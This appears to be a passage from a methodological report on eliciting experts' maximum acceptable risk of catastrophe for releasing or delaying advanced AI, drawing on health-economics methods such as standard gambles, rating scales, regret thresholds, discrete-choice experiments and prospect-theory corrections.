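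The interviewer could catch the conflict earlier by borrowing from the composite task, in which respondents say whether a state is better or worse than death before its value is measured. The interviewer would first ask the expert whether she would release the model at 2% if waiting were impossible. If she says no, her break-even probability is below 2%, and a later answer of one year would obviously contradict that. The delays offered should also increase by months, since yearly steps could hide real differences between experts, as they may have done with arthritis.

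### Calculated delays for advanced AI

Analysts have also calculated how long to delay advanced AI using assumed values instead of asking people for theirs. Bostrom (2026) does this for superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would cure ageing and raise this to 1,400. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching raises life expectancy whenever the risk of killing everyone is below about 97%. This figure comes from the same break-even formula, with 1,360 years to gain and 40 to lose.

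The picture changes when waiting is possible. In Bostrom's next model, people die at a rate of m₀ = 1/40 a year before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after it. The risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and safety work reduces it at a continuous rate r. The best time to wait is

t\* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if this is negative. According to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, if the risk falls by 10% of its current level each year, the best wait is about eight months for a starting risk of 20% and 9.4 years for a starting risk of 50%.

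Rearranging the formula shows that, when waiting is worthwhile, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), whatever the starting risk. This threshold is about 19% if the risk falls by 10% a year and about 3% if it falls by 50% a year. The option of waiting therefore lowers the acceptable risk from 97% to 19% or 3%, even though people value their lives the same as before. So anyone who asks an expert for a maximum acceptable risk has to say whether the alternative is to release the system later or never.

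The results also depend heavily on the person. With ten years left to live instead of forty, the 19% becomes 48%. Bostrom accepts that the old and the sick should generally want an earlier launch, and that the young can wait longer. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. People who answered on their behalf underestimated how reluctant the patients were to give up time. AI experts who answer for the public could easily make the same mistake.

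Further assumptions change the eight-month wait. Discounting at 3% a year lengthens it to 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait disappears. If each extra year of life is also worth less than the one before, the wait is 1.1 years. Bostrom bases this last adjustment on health economists' estimates of how people value longer lives, so here the model does draw on people's preferences. In a more elaborate version, safety work goes fastest once the system exists, and the best plan is often to build it quickly and then pause for a few months or years.

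Bostrom counts only people alive today, and this choice probably matters more than any of his parameters. He notes that his earlier work, which included possible future people, found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced existential risk. In the essay *full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's new paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't imply any particular policy.

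According to other models, delay could greatly reduce risk for the time lost. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) puts the probability of a global catastrophe at 80% if the competitors race, 6.7% if they all pause for 24 months and 2.3% if they pause for 36. With a 20-year horizon, the delay formula gives an L/b of about 2 for the third year of the pause, so anyone who thinks the catastrophe is worse than losing two years of benefit should want that year. But the third year may not be available, because in the model's baseline the last review date that such an agreement can support is at about 19 months. The benefit of waiting is also uncertain. If the period of rapid AI progress takes 36 months at full speed instead of 18, a 24-month pause still leaves a 26% risk.

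In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) considers a regulator who wants to cap the monthly risk and limit the total delay to 12 months, because a rival would need about a year to catch up. If a company develops the system at full speed, the probability of catastrophe is 75%, a figure based on the judgement of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. The company could instead put all its computing power into safety research first and then develop the system at the normal pace. If the research is just productive enough for this plan to meet both limits, the probability falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services.

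Gan reports the risk and the loss from delay separately. An elicited value for L/b would allow one to be converted into the other, but with a risk this high the conversion is hardly needed. If a catastrophe destroyed all five years of services, the slower plan would more than triple their expected value, even after the 13% loss, so someone who cared only about the services would choose it. The value judgement becomes important when the remaining risk is a few per cent and another year of work would remove only part of it.

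These models tend to use experts for probabilities, if they use them at all. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) calculates how high the risk must be before a state does better by pausing, and bases its 15% risk of catastrophe on surveys of researchers. The surveys measured what researchers expected to happen, but not how long they would wait to prevent a catastrophe.

Public proposals don't answer that question either. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. Gan cites an argument by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, that slowing down could give safety work another year or two. The 2040 date is the delay supporters want, while the year or two is an estimate of how much time is available. To turn the 2040 proposal into a trade-off, an interviewer would have to ask its supporters how much the risk would fall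 by then, and whether they would still wait if the same reduction took until 2060.

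## Direct ratings of risk, benefit and acceptability

A respondent can rate an outcome in seconds, without weighing odds of death or years of life. Crump, Lau and colleagues (2018), in *Testing the feasibility of eliciting preferences for health states from adolescents*, gave 144 young Americans an online survey with three kinds of question. All of them finished the ratings, but only 76% finished the time trade-offs. Ratings may therefore suit a survey of busy AI experts, but the scores are much harder to turn into a deployment threshold than trade-off answers are.

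### From a mark on a line to a value between 0 and 1

The usual format in health research is the visual analogue scale, a line with a label at each end. According to *Visual Analogue Scales* (McCabe and Stevens, 2004), researchers first used it to measure people's responses to physical stimuli such as heat. To value health states, the respondent puts the best state at one end and the worst at the other, then places the others so that the gaps between them match how much better or worse each one is. On a numbered scale, such as 1 to 6, she picks a number instead. On an agreement scale, she reads a statement and chooses an answer from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

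If the line runs from death at 0 to perfect health at 100, the analyst divides the score by 100. But Åström, Thet Lwin and colleagues (2023), in *Use of the visual analogue scale for health state valuation*, found that only 16% of 308 studies used those ends and numbers. The most common choice, at 38%, was the worst and best health imaginable. The analyst then also needs the respondent's marks for death and perfect health:

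value = (score − score for death) / (score for perfect health − score for death).

If a patient rates death at 10, perfect health at 95 and her illness at 70, the illness has a value of (70 − 10)/(95 − 10), or about 0.71.

The criticism Åström and colleagues encountered most often was that the rating task involves no risk or sacrifice. For example, the security engineer would accept at most a 4% chance of a deadly cyberattack on hospitals in return for releasing a coding assistant. To be consistent with that gamble, she would have to mark "no release" at 96 on a line from the attack (0) to a safe release (100). If she marks it at 80, she indicates only that not releasing is much closer to the good end than to the bad one, not that she would accept a 20% chance of 300 deaths.

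An agreement scale has a similar problem. If the engineer strongly agrees that a 5% chance of the attack is too high, we learn that her limit is below 5%, but not what it is. Asking her to rate a series of statements with different percentages would locate the limit, but that amounts to using a choice list.

### How the marks go wrong

Many people avoid the ends of a scale, a habit called end-aversion. *Do visual analogue scale (VAS) derived standard gamble (SG) utilities agree with Health Utilities Index utilities?* cites an estimate that people place states near the healthy end 1.78 times too far from it. If the engineer did this, her mark for "no release" would be 7.1 points from the top instead of 4. An analyst who treated the mark as a utility would report a maximum acceptable risk of 7.1%.

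People also tend to spread their answers across the whole line, so each score depends on the other items being placed. In the range-frequency model, a mark is a weighted average of the item's true position and its rank. With three outcomes on the line, "no release" ranks in the middle, at 50. If the engineer gives equal weight to position and rank, she marks it at (96 + 50)/2 = 73, and her apparent limit is 27%.

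Now the interviewer adds a fourth outcome, a brief attack that cancels appointments but kills nobody. This outcome ranks between "no release" and the deadly attack, so "no release" moves up to rank position 67. The engineer marks "no release" at about 81, and her apparent limit drops to 19%, although she has not changed her mind.

This problem occurs in health research. *Testing the interval-level measurement property of multi-item visual analogue scales* (2006) found that the set of states people saw together significantly affected their scores. An analyst can estimate how much weight respondents give to rank and correct the scores for it. McCabe and Stevens report that Robinson, Loomes and Jones-Lee did this in *Visual analogue scales, standard gambles, and relative risk aversion*, and that the corrected scores were consistent with a measure of how strongly people preferred each state.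 Respondents also differ in how they use the scale. Essink-Bot, Stuifbergen and colleagues (2007) had 212 people value the same six health states by three methods, and concluded in *Individual differences in the use of the response scale determine valuations* that these differences determine the values people give. So two experts who score the same outcome at 60 and 80 may not disagree about it.

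Rounding matters most near the top of the line, where rounding 96 down to 90 raises an engineer's apparent limit from 4% to 10%. *The visual analog rating scale of health-related quality of life* (Shmueli, 2005) examined more than 4,500 ratings and found that scores ending in zero became less common towards 100, so people may be more precise there. But a limit of 1 in 10,000 would need a mark at 99.99, which is a hundredth of a millimetre from the end of a ten-centimetre line.

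Some health economists convert ratings into standard-gamble utilities with a curve. A common version is

u = 1 − (1 − v)^k,

where v is the rating on a scale from 0 to 1 and k is a number estimated from people who did both tasks. With k = 2, a rating of 0.80 becomes a utility of 0.96, which is a maximum acceptable risk of 4%. With k = 1.5, the same rating gives about 9%.

Torrance, Feeny and Furlong (2001), in *Visual analog scales*, recommended a limited role for ratings. They advised estimating a new curve for each study because no single curve had worked for every study. McCabe and Stevens replied that other types of curve sometimes fit better, and that nobody had resolved how to correct the biases in the ratings before fitting a curve. They wanted health researchers to stop using the scale to measure preferences. AI releases present a further difficulty, because estimating the curve's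 parameter k would require the gambles that the ratings were supposed to replace.

### How much safer a technology should be

Psychologists have also asked people directly whether they find a risk acceptable. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked members of the Oregon League of Women Voters and their husbands to rate 30 activities and technologies, including food colouring, skiing and nuclear power. In *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016), Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study online with 75 Americans.

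One group rated each item's benefit to society, ignoring its risks, and another rated its risk of death, ignoring its benefits. Each participant gave the lowest item a 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so an item twice as risky as the lowest got a 20. Everyone then judged whether each item's current risk was too high, acceptable, or lower than it needed to be. The instructions defined an acceptable level as one where more safety would not be worth what it would take to achieve. Participants who thought the risk was too high said how many times safer the item should be, and the researchers divided the risk rating by this number to get an acceptable risk. In the repeat study, people who had rated risk gave motor vehicles a 50 and wanted them 7.9 times safer, so the acceptable risk was 6.3.

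In 1978, half of the judgements were that an item should be safer. Perceived risk was not significantly related to perceived benefit, but acceptable risk rose with perceived benefit, with a correlation of 0.42 among participants who had rated risk and 0.31 among those who had rated benefit. Participants seemed to tolerate more risk from more useful things, although benefit explained less than a fifth of the variation in acceptable risk.

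Fox-Glassman and Weber could not reproduce this. Their correlations were slightly negative and not significantly different from zero, even though their participants ranked the items by risk and by benefit in much the same order as in 1978. The answers about acceptability were also strange. Participants who rated risk put handguns highest, at 77, but on average wanted them made hardly any safer. They rated skiing only 29 but wanted it made 12 times safer. This group had only 33 people, so a few extreme answers may explain these results.

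Even a reliable answer of this type is hard to use for setting a threshold, because an acceptable risk of 6.3 isn't a probability. For cars, an analyst could look up the real death rate. If driving killed 1 person in 10,000 each year, "7.9 times safer" would mean 1 in 79,000. Frontier AI has no such statistic, so an expert who wants a model to be ten times safer starts from whatever risk she believes it has now. The interviewer would have to supply that starting risk or ask her for it.

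### When one expert rates both risk and benefit

Fischhoff and his colleagues used separate groups for risk and benefit. When the same people rate both, researchers often find that people who see more risk see less benefit. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, suggest that people may adjust the two judgements to avoid feeling torn. A technology can be both dangerous and useful, so the pattern may come from the raters rather than from the technologies. However, in *Characterising the Perceived Risks and Benefits of Some Health Issues*, a 1984 study of 159 people, the direction of the relationship depended on which health issue they were judging.

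This matters for a threshold because the break-even probability, B / (B + L), depends on both judgements. Suppose two experts should both set the limit at 2%, because for each of them the harm is really 49 times as bad as the benefit is good. One likes the technology, which leads her to double B and halve L, and her limit rises to 7.5%. The other dislikes it and does the reverse, so her limit falls to 0.5%. Each judgement is off by only a factor of two, but the limits differ by a factor of 15. Asking one group of experts about B and another about L would prevent this, provided both groups use the same unit.

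### Ratings of AI by experts and the public

In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the same research group surveyed 1,100 members of the German public about what AI might do within ten years. Each person saw 15 of 71 statements, such as "AI raises living standards", and rated them on six-point scales for likelihood, personal risk, usefulness and how positive or negative the development would be. When the researchers averaged the answers to each statement, the risk and usefulness ratings together accounted for 96.4% of the variance in how positive or negative people rated the developments.

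To compare experts with the public, Brauner and colleagues asked 119 academic AI experts, 77 of them from Germany, to rate the 71 statements. Ratings in the table are on a scale from −100 to 100. The weights come from a regression that predicts each person's average rating of overall value from their average ratings of risk and benefit.

| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Mean perceived risk | 19.3 | 34.7 |
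| Mean perceived benefit | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| Mean overall value | −4.0 | −19.7 |
| Weight on risk | −0.195 | −0.361 |
| Weight on benefit | 0.623 | 0.703 |
| Correlation of risk and benefit | −0.295 | −0.639 |

For people who gave the same benefit rating, the regression predicts that a risk rating ten points higher goes with an overall value rating about two points lower among experts and 3.6 points lower among the public. The experts also saw less risk than the public did. Both differences are reasons to be careful about letting AI experts set a threshold for everyone else, although the experts were a convenience sample and the differences between the groups were generally small.

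The weights can't provide a maximum acceptable risk. For the experts, the regression equation is

overall value = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit.

At a benefit rating of 50, overall value reaches zero when the risk rating is 108, which is above the scale's maximum of 100. The experts did not mean that they would accept any risk from a moderately useful development, although a literal reading implies it. They were rating risk on a six-point scale, not estimating a probability, and calling a development positive doesn't mean they would decide to release it. The weights also describe differences between people, so they don't show how much risk any one person would exchange for a benefit.

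The risk ratings also seem to mix severity with probability. The experts gave "AI destroys humanity" a risk of only 30.7, compared with 74.4 for "AI knows everything about me". They rated the overall value of extinction at −80.8 but thought it very unlikely (−76.0), which is probably why they rated its risk so low. An analyst who used their risk scores as the severity L would therefore count the low probability twice. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that quick ratings of brief scenarios capture emotional reactions more than careful weighing. The median expert finished the survey in 9.5 minutes.

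### Turning two regret ratings into a threshold

Ratings can produce a threshold if the questions cover the two mistakes a decision-maker could make. Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2010), in *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis*, proposed this for doctors, because they considered the standard gamble and time trade-off slow, complicated and prone to bias. The doctor rates two regrets from 0 (none) to 100 (the most she could feel). The first is her regret if she failed to give a treatment that the patient turned out to need, R₁. The second is her regret if she gave a treatment that turned out to be unnecessary, R₂. She should treat when the probability of disease is above

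1 / (1 + R₁/R₂).

If she answers 60 and 30, she considers failing to treat twice as bad as treating needlessly, and the threshold is 33%. This is the medical threshold formula from Djulbegovic and colleagues, with regrets in place of the gain and harm from treatment. Tsalatsanis and colleagues state that the threshold is 100% if the doctor would feel no regret about unnecessary treatment. This must be a mistake, because the formula approaches 0% as R₂ shrinks, and a doctor who would not regret unnecessary treatment should treat everyone.

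For an AI release, the two mistakes are withholding a model that would have been safe and releasing one that causes the harm. The first regret corresponds to B and the second to L, so

p\* = regret of withholding / (regret of withholding + regret of releasing).

An expert who answers 10 for withholding and 90 for releasing has a maximum acceptable risk of 10%.

The method is quick, and it avoids the main weakness of a single rating because it compares the two errors directly. But the expert still doesn't have to give anything up, and the formula works only if a regret of 60 is twice a regret of 30. The scales' limited range is a more serious problem for AI. With whole numbers, the most cautious answer above zero is 1 for withholding and 100 for releasing, which gives a threshold of about 1%, so an expert can't express a limit of 1 in 10,000. Since 100 is the most regret a person can feel,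 an expert may also give the same score to an attack that kills 300 people and one that kills 300,000.

It also matters whose regret the interviewer measures. A developer who releases a harmful model will probably find out that it was harmful, but one who withholds a safe model may never learn that it was safe. A developer's ratings could therefore reflect what she expects to learn as well as the harm to other people.

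*Extensions to Regret-based Decision Curve Analysis* describes an online version that asks terminally ill patients considering hospice care to confirm a summary of their preferences. An AI expert should also see her threshold, since she may not realise that answers of 10 and 90 imply accepting a one-in-ten chance of the attack.

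## Whether the methods agree and the answers stay stable

An expert may give different limits when questioned by different methods. The security engineer accepted a 4% chance of the hospital attack in her gamble, but her ratings of the same outcomes could easily imply 7% or 27%. Before a company bases a deployment threshold on her answer, it should check whether she would have answered differently if asked by another method, on another day or with an equivalent question.

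Researchers can compare two methods' answers for the same outcome (agreement), ask people the same question again later (repeatability), or look for contradictions among a person's answers to one method (internal consistency). These tests can expose errors but can't prove that an answer is right, because a preference has no observable true value. If two methods disagree, at least one is distorting the answer, but they may also agree because they share a bias. A respondent who gives the same answer a week later may have a settled view or may just remember what she said. If her answer changes, she may have been guessing before or may have thought harder since. A person who exaggerates every small risk can still give answers that don't contradict each other.

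### Gambles, time trade-offs and ratings

Since standard gambles usually give the highest values and ratings the lowest, gambles should usually lead to stricter deployment thresholds than ratings. But the averages Morimoto and Fukui compiled include many exceptions. The last four rows of this table break the usual order.

| Condition and respondents | Rating | Time trade-off | Standard gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
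| Leg pain from narrowed arteries, patients | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Weakness on one side after a stroke, patients with other diseases | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Severe angina, healthy volunteers | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Angina, patients | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Kidney failure treated by haemodialysis, patients | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Kidney transplant, patients | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Mild dementia, healthy volunteers | 0.73 | 0.65 | not reported |

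Some of the exceptions may be due to who took part. For kidney transplants, 139 patients gave ratings, 352 did time trade-offs and 66 did gambles, so the averages come from different sets of patients.

Doctor, Bleichrodt and Lin (2010), in *Health Utility Bias*, made a fairer comparison by combining 27 studies in which the same people valued the same imaginary illnesses by rating and by at least one other method. They measured each gap between two methods as an effect size, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of people's individual differences. Ratings were lower than gambles, with an effect size of −0.23 among 1,318 people. Ratings and time trade-offs did not differ significantly (0.04 among 2,206 people). So, at least for imaginary illnesses, it is reasonable to expect gambles to give the highest values on average, but not to expect ratings to give the lowest.

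Doctor and colleagues argue that this also shows which methods are biased. A rating depends on the other items on the scale, but these vary from study to study, so the errors they cause should mostly cancel out. If the average rating is about right, the average gamble value is too high and the average time trade-off value is about right. However, end-aversion could push ratings in the same direction in every study, and Doctor and colleagues concede that ratings may have an unidentified systematic bias.

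The methods agree poorly for individuals. Doctor and colleagues found two studies that reported correlations between individuals' answers by different methods. The average correlations were 0.23 and 0.25 for ratings and time trade-offs, and 0.16 and 0.22 for ratings and gambles. *Construct validity of the interview Time Trade-Off and computer Time Trade-Off* reports a similar pattern in patients with rheumatoid arthritis, whose time trade-off values correlated poorly with their ratings of pain and general health. Excluding patients who refused to give up any time raised the correlations for the interview version to a moderate 0.38 and 0.42 (ignoring the sign).

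### Discrete-choice experiments

In a discrete-choice experiment, respondents make a series of choices between options that differ in several features at once, and the analyst works out from the choices how much each feature matters. If the features of an option are x₁, x₂ and so on, its value is

V = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …,

where each β is the weight of a feature. In the basic model, the probability that a respondent chooses option A over option B is

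exp(V_A) / (exp(V_A) + exp(V_B)).

The analyst looks for the weights that best explain the choices. The maximum acceptable risk is the increase in risk that cancels out the value of the benefit.

*Maximum Acceptable Risk Estimation based on a Discrete Choice Experiment* (Veldwijk, DiSantostefano and colleagues, 2023) used this method with 982 British adults. The participants imagined that they had a 60% chance of developing rheumatoid arthritis within two years, and made 15 choices between two preventive treatments and no treatment. Each percentage point of arthritis risk had a weight of −0.05, and each point of serious infection risk −0.14. A treatment that cut arthritis risk by 40 points was therefore worth 40 × 0.05 = 2. Dividing by 0.14 gives a maximum acceptable increase in serious infection risk of about 14 points.

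The same people also did the threshold technique, one risk at a time.

| Risk | Discrete-choice experiment | Threshold technique |
|---|---|---|
| Mild side effects | 50.8 points | 18.1 points |
| Serious infection | 14.0 points | 10.2 points |
| Serious side effects | 1.2 points | 1.4 points |

Veldwijk and colleagues emphasise that the confidence intervals overlapped for the two serious harms. This is weak evidence of agreement, because wide intervals overlap easily, and the overlap for infection disappeared in some other versions of the model. The highest risks shown in the choice experiment were 10% for mild side effects, 5% for infection and 0.1% for serious side effects. All three of its estimates are above these levels, so they are extrapolations, and the estimate for serious side effects is 12 times the highest risk shown. A choice experiment about AI could have the same problem if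 its designers misjudge the range of acceptable risks.

The average can also misrepresent the group, as it did for the patients with aneurysms. In the threshold exercise, 52.6% of participants set their limit for serious side effects between 0.1% and 1%, so the median was no higher than 1%, while the mean was 1.4%.

Fairchild, Reed and Gonzalez (2023) warn that a maximum acceptable risk from a choice experiment normally assumes that every other risk stays the same. The British participants would accept either a 14-point increase in infection risk or a 1.2-point increase in the risk of serious side effects, but not both, since either would cancel out the whole benefit. Similarly, if an AI system increased the risks of both cyberattacks and fraud to just below their separate limits, the two together could be well above what respondents would accept.

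### Equal averages, different people

The two methods agreed much better in a study of patients with peripheral artery disease, in which narrowed arteries restrict blood flow, usually to the legs. Doctors can reopen the arteries, but some patients need the procedure again. In *Means Can Be Deceiving*, Sutphin, Wallace and Reed (2026) asked 249 patients how much extra risk of death they would accept for a device that made a repeat procedure less likely. The baseline risk of dying within five years was 8%.

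*Comparing Maximum-Acceptable Risk Estimates from 2 Preference-Elicitation Methods*, an earlier conference report by Sutphin, Wallace and colleagues, describes the design. The patients came from seven US medical centres. In the choice experiment, they answered eight questions about pairs of devices with different risks of death and of a repeat procedure at two and five years. In the threshold exercise, one device always cut the chance of a repeat procedure from 30% to 10% at two years and from 40% to 30% at five years. Its five-year risk of death rose from 8% to as much as 20%, in steps of two percentage points.

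The mean maximum acceptable risk was 13.0% in the choice experiment and 13.8% in the threshold exercise. Sutphin and colleagues define their measure as an increase above 8%, but the threshold questions stopped at a total of 20%, so these figures are almost certainly total risks. If so, the patients would accept an average increase of 5 to 6 points. The means still differed by less than a point after the researchers adjusted for which exercise came first.

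But for 48.2% of the patients, the two results differed by more than two points, over a third of the average increase they would accept. In the conference report, the differences ranged from 0 to 12 points and averaged 2.5.

The mean and median don't show whether each patient gave the same answer by both methods. Suppose five patients have limits of 10%, 12%, 14%, 16% and 18% respectively by one method, and 18%, 16%, 14%, 12% and 10% by the other. The mean and median are 14% both times, but the most cautious patient has become the least cautious, and only the third patient has given the same answer twice.

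Some of the disagreement in the device study may come from the statistical method rather than the patients. Eight choices are too few to estimate one person's weights precisely, so the model used the whole sample to help estimate them, which pulls individual results towards the average. The threshold exercise doesn't pull results towards the average in this way.

But people can also contradict themselves in ways that don't depend on a model. In the British study, 27 people refused every risk in the threshold exercise, but only 12 of them always chose no treatment in the choice experiment. Another 35 people always chose no treatment in the choice experiment but accepted some risk in the threshold exercise. Even an apparently absolute refusal may therefore depend on how the interviewer asks.

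### Asking the same question again

Retests show a similar pattern. In *Obstetrical outcome valuations by patients, professionals, and laypersons*, people valued outcomes of childbirth for mother and baby using ratings and time trade-offs, then repeated both 3 to 16 days later. The ratings agreed substantially between the two sessions in every group. The time trade-offs agreed only moderately overall, and agreement varied widely between groups, although it was substantial for patients. The features of the outcomes and the respondents left 17% of the variation in ratings unexplained, compared with 33% for the time trade-offs.

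Crump and colleagues retested adolescents on all three methods and found weak agreement for each. They used Kendall's tau-a, which is the share of pairs of respondents who stay in the same order minus the share who swap places. It would be 1 if everyone kept the same rank and about 0 if the ranks were random. It ranged from 0.20 to 0.40 for ratings and from 0.22 to 0.38 for time trade-offs, and was 0.25 and 0.37 for the two gambles. At 0.3, with no ties, about a third of pairs swap places. Tied pairs count as neither, so many identical answers would lower the score even if nobody changed their mind.

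Even people who are comfortable with numbers answer inconsistently. In Tversky and Kahneman's *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford chose between gambles and certain sums in three sessions several days apart. Tversky and Kahneman used these choices to estimate the certain sum that each student found as good as each gamble. They repeated six gambles, and the estimates from different sessions had an average correlation of 0.55. If the students' real preferences didn't change, 45% of the variation between students was noise. Nobody appears to have run a similar retest with AI experts on a release decision, so it is unclear how much their answers would vary.

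### Probability weighting and loss aversion

Gambles and other methods may disagree partly because people depart from expected utility in predictable ways. Tversky and Kahneman measured two of these departures in an experiment with students. One is probability weighting, where people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. The other is loss aversion, where a loss matters more to people than a gain of the same size.

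For gains, the authors described the weighting with the curve

w⁺(s) = s^γ / (s^γ + (1 − s)^γ)^(1/γ),

where s is the stated probability. The curve for losses, w⁻, has the same form. The median exponent was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. On these curves, a 1% chance of a loss has the influence that a 4.0% chance should have, and a 99% chance of a gain counts as only 91%. The median loss-aversion coefficient was 2.25, which means that losing an amount hurt 2.25 times as much as gaining it pleased.

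Probability weighting and loss aversion both make a gamble look worse than it is. Bleichrodt (2002) argues in *A new explanation for the difference* that these effects help explain why gambles and time trade-offs give different values, along with scale compatibility, a tendency to focus too much on the unit the answer is in. According to Doctor and colleagues, both effects raise the value people give an illness when it is measured with a gamble. Time trade-offs have biases in both directions, which may largely cancel out.

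Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, proposed a correction for gambles. In a release decision, let the harmful outcome be worth 0, a safe release 1 and no release U. A respondent who takes no release as her starting point sees a safe release as a gain of 1 − U and a harmful one as a loss of U. She is indifferent when the chance of a safe release is s. If k is the loss-aversion coefficient, this means that

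w⁺(s)(1 − U) = k·w⁻(1 − s)·U,

which gives

U = w⁺(s) / (w⁺(s) + k·w⁻(1 − s)).

The corrected maximum acceptable risk is 1 − U. Suppose an expert says her limit is 1%, so s is 0.99. With Tversky and Kahneman's medians, w⁺(0.99) is 0.912 and w⁻(0.01) is 0.040. Multiplying 0.040 by 2.25 gives 0.089, so U is 0.912/(0.912 + 0.089), or 0.911. Her corrected limit is 8.9%.

| Stated limit | Corrected for weighting only | Corrected for loss aversion only | Corrected for both | How many times as bad the harm is as the benefit is good, before and after both corrections |
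|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 10.6% | 8.6% | 21% | 24 and 3.7 |
| 1% | 4.2% | 2.2% | 8.9% | 99 and 10 |
| 0.01% | 0.17% | 0.022% | 0.39% | 9,999 and 255 |

The engineer who accepted a 4% chance of a deadly attack on hospitals would probably be alarmed to be told that her real limit was 21%.

The correction seems to work for averages. In an experiment, Bleichrodt and colleagues used it to remove the disagreement between gambles that vary the odds and gambles that vary the certain outcome. Doctor and colleagues corrected the average gamble results in their review for the same biases, and the gap between gambles and ratings shrank from −0.23 to 0.01. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, measured loss aversion, probability weighting and attitudes to length of life instead of assuming standard figures. After they corrected for these, the differences between time trade-offs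 and gambles disappeared for all three illnesses they tested.

The standard correction can still go wrong in a particular case. It lowers the healthy volunteers' gamble value for moderate angina from 0.90 to 0.66, below both their time trade-off value (0.83) and their rating (0.72).

*Probability Weighting in Choice under Risk* (Bleichrodt, 2001) found that people were internally inconsistent. They gave systematically different utilities for one-stage and two-stage gambles that should have been equivalent, and correcting for probability weighting made the difference larger. An interviewer who breaks a tiny risk of catastrophe into two gambles with larger probabilities relies on the same equivalence, so she shouldn't assume that the correction will remove the inconsistency.

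### Whether to correct an expert's answer

The corrected 8.9% extrapolates far beyond the evidence. Tversky and Kahneman claim a reasonably good fit only for probabilities between 5% and 95%, and they used amounts of up to $400. They asked only two questions about a 1% chance of a loss. The median student treated a 1% chance of losing $200 like a certain loss of $3 (1.5% of the possible loss), and a 1% chance of losing $400 like a certain loss of $14 (3.5%). Using the same curve for a 0.01% chance of a catastrophe assumes that it keeps its shape for much smaller probabilities and much larger harms than they tested.

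Researchers also disagree about loss aversion. Some papers claim that it depends on context and disappears when the stakes are small. Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2023), in *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size*, reply that these papers may have confused loss aversion with other effects, such as probability weighting. Even if Bleichrodt and L'Haridon are right, the median from 25 students may not suit a particular expert. Mellers and Yin (2023), in *Reference-Point Theory*, argue that people differ in how strongly they react to gains and losses, and that some react more strongly to gains. With the same weighting curves, the corrected limit is 4.2% for an expert with a loss aversion coefficient of 1 and about 15% for one with a coefficient of 4.

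The result also depends on which outcome people treat as their starting point. Mellers and Yin, like the correction, assume it is the certain option. But an employee who has spent a year preparing a launch may take a safe release for granted and see holding the model back as a loss. Both options then involve only losses, so loss aversion cancels out and a stated 1% becomes about 4%.

Even a perfectly measured bias may not be a mistake. An expert may believe that it is worse for a company to cause an attack than to withhold an equally large benefit. Her answers will look loss-averse, and correcting for loss aversion will remove a moral view that she would defend. Probability weighting is harder to defend, since few people would insist on treating 1% as 4% once they noticed they were doing it. That might favour correcting for weighting alone, but the weighting curve has to be extrapolated for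 rare harms.

Bleichrodt and colleagues recommend using corrected values when interviewers can't discuss the biases with respondents. An interviewer with a few AI experts can usually discuss them. The interviewer can tell an expert that a limit of 1% implies the harm is 99 times as bad as the benefit is good, and that the correction would make it only ten times as bad, then ask which is closer to the expert's view. The corrected figure is useful for challenging the expert's answer, but it shouldn't replace that answer unless the expert agrees.

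Much of the evidence for stability comes from the averages of large groups. Even for groups, it covers only some pairs of methods and some kinds of harm, and it doesn't show that any one person's limit is stable. A panel of AI experts will probably be too small to get the full benefit of averaging. If the differences in the device study followed a bell curve centred on zero, an average absolute difference of 2.5 points would mean a standard deviation of about 3. The standard deviation of the average would be about 0.2 points for 249 people but about 1 point for a panel of ten, which is as large as the whole limit if the experts would accept a 1% risk.

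## How the order of questions changes the answers

A large panel averages out random errors, but not errors that push every expert's answer in the same direction, which the order of an interview can cause. To ask the security engineer about the hospital attack, an interviewer must choose which elicitation method to use first, which harm to ask about first, what probability to start the search from, and whether to describe the coding assistant's benefits before its risks. These choices don't change how bad the attack is, so her limit ought to stay the same.

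The order of events within a scenario is different from the order of questions, although *Behavioral Theories That Have Influenced the Way Health State Preferences Are Elicited* (Henstock, Wong and colleagues, 2022) classes both as order effects. An expert may reasonably think an attack is worse if it comes before the programmers have gained anything. That is part of her view, and the interviewer should not try to correct it.

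### Where the search starts and which method comes first

People who start from a given number tend to stay too close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Suppose the engineer finds it hard to choose at any risk between 2% and 6%. She may stop at 2%, where her doubts begin, if the interviewer starts at 0% and goes up, but at 6% if the interviewer starts at 50% and comes down.

*The effect of search procedures on utility elicitations* (Lenert, Cher and Goldstein, 1998) compared a titration with a ping-pong search in a randomised trial. Paid healthy volunteers valued life with two complications of Gaucher's disease, using computer programs that were identical apart from the search. Average values were 0.10 to 0.15 higher with titration, for both gambles and time trade-offs. In the gambles, the titration group therefore accepted 10 to 15 percentage points less risk. The gap remained when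 the volunteers repeated the tasks in the second and third weeks, so an answer can be stable because the procedure distorts it the same way each time.

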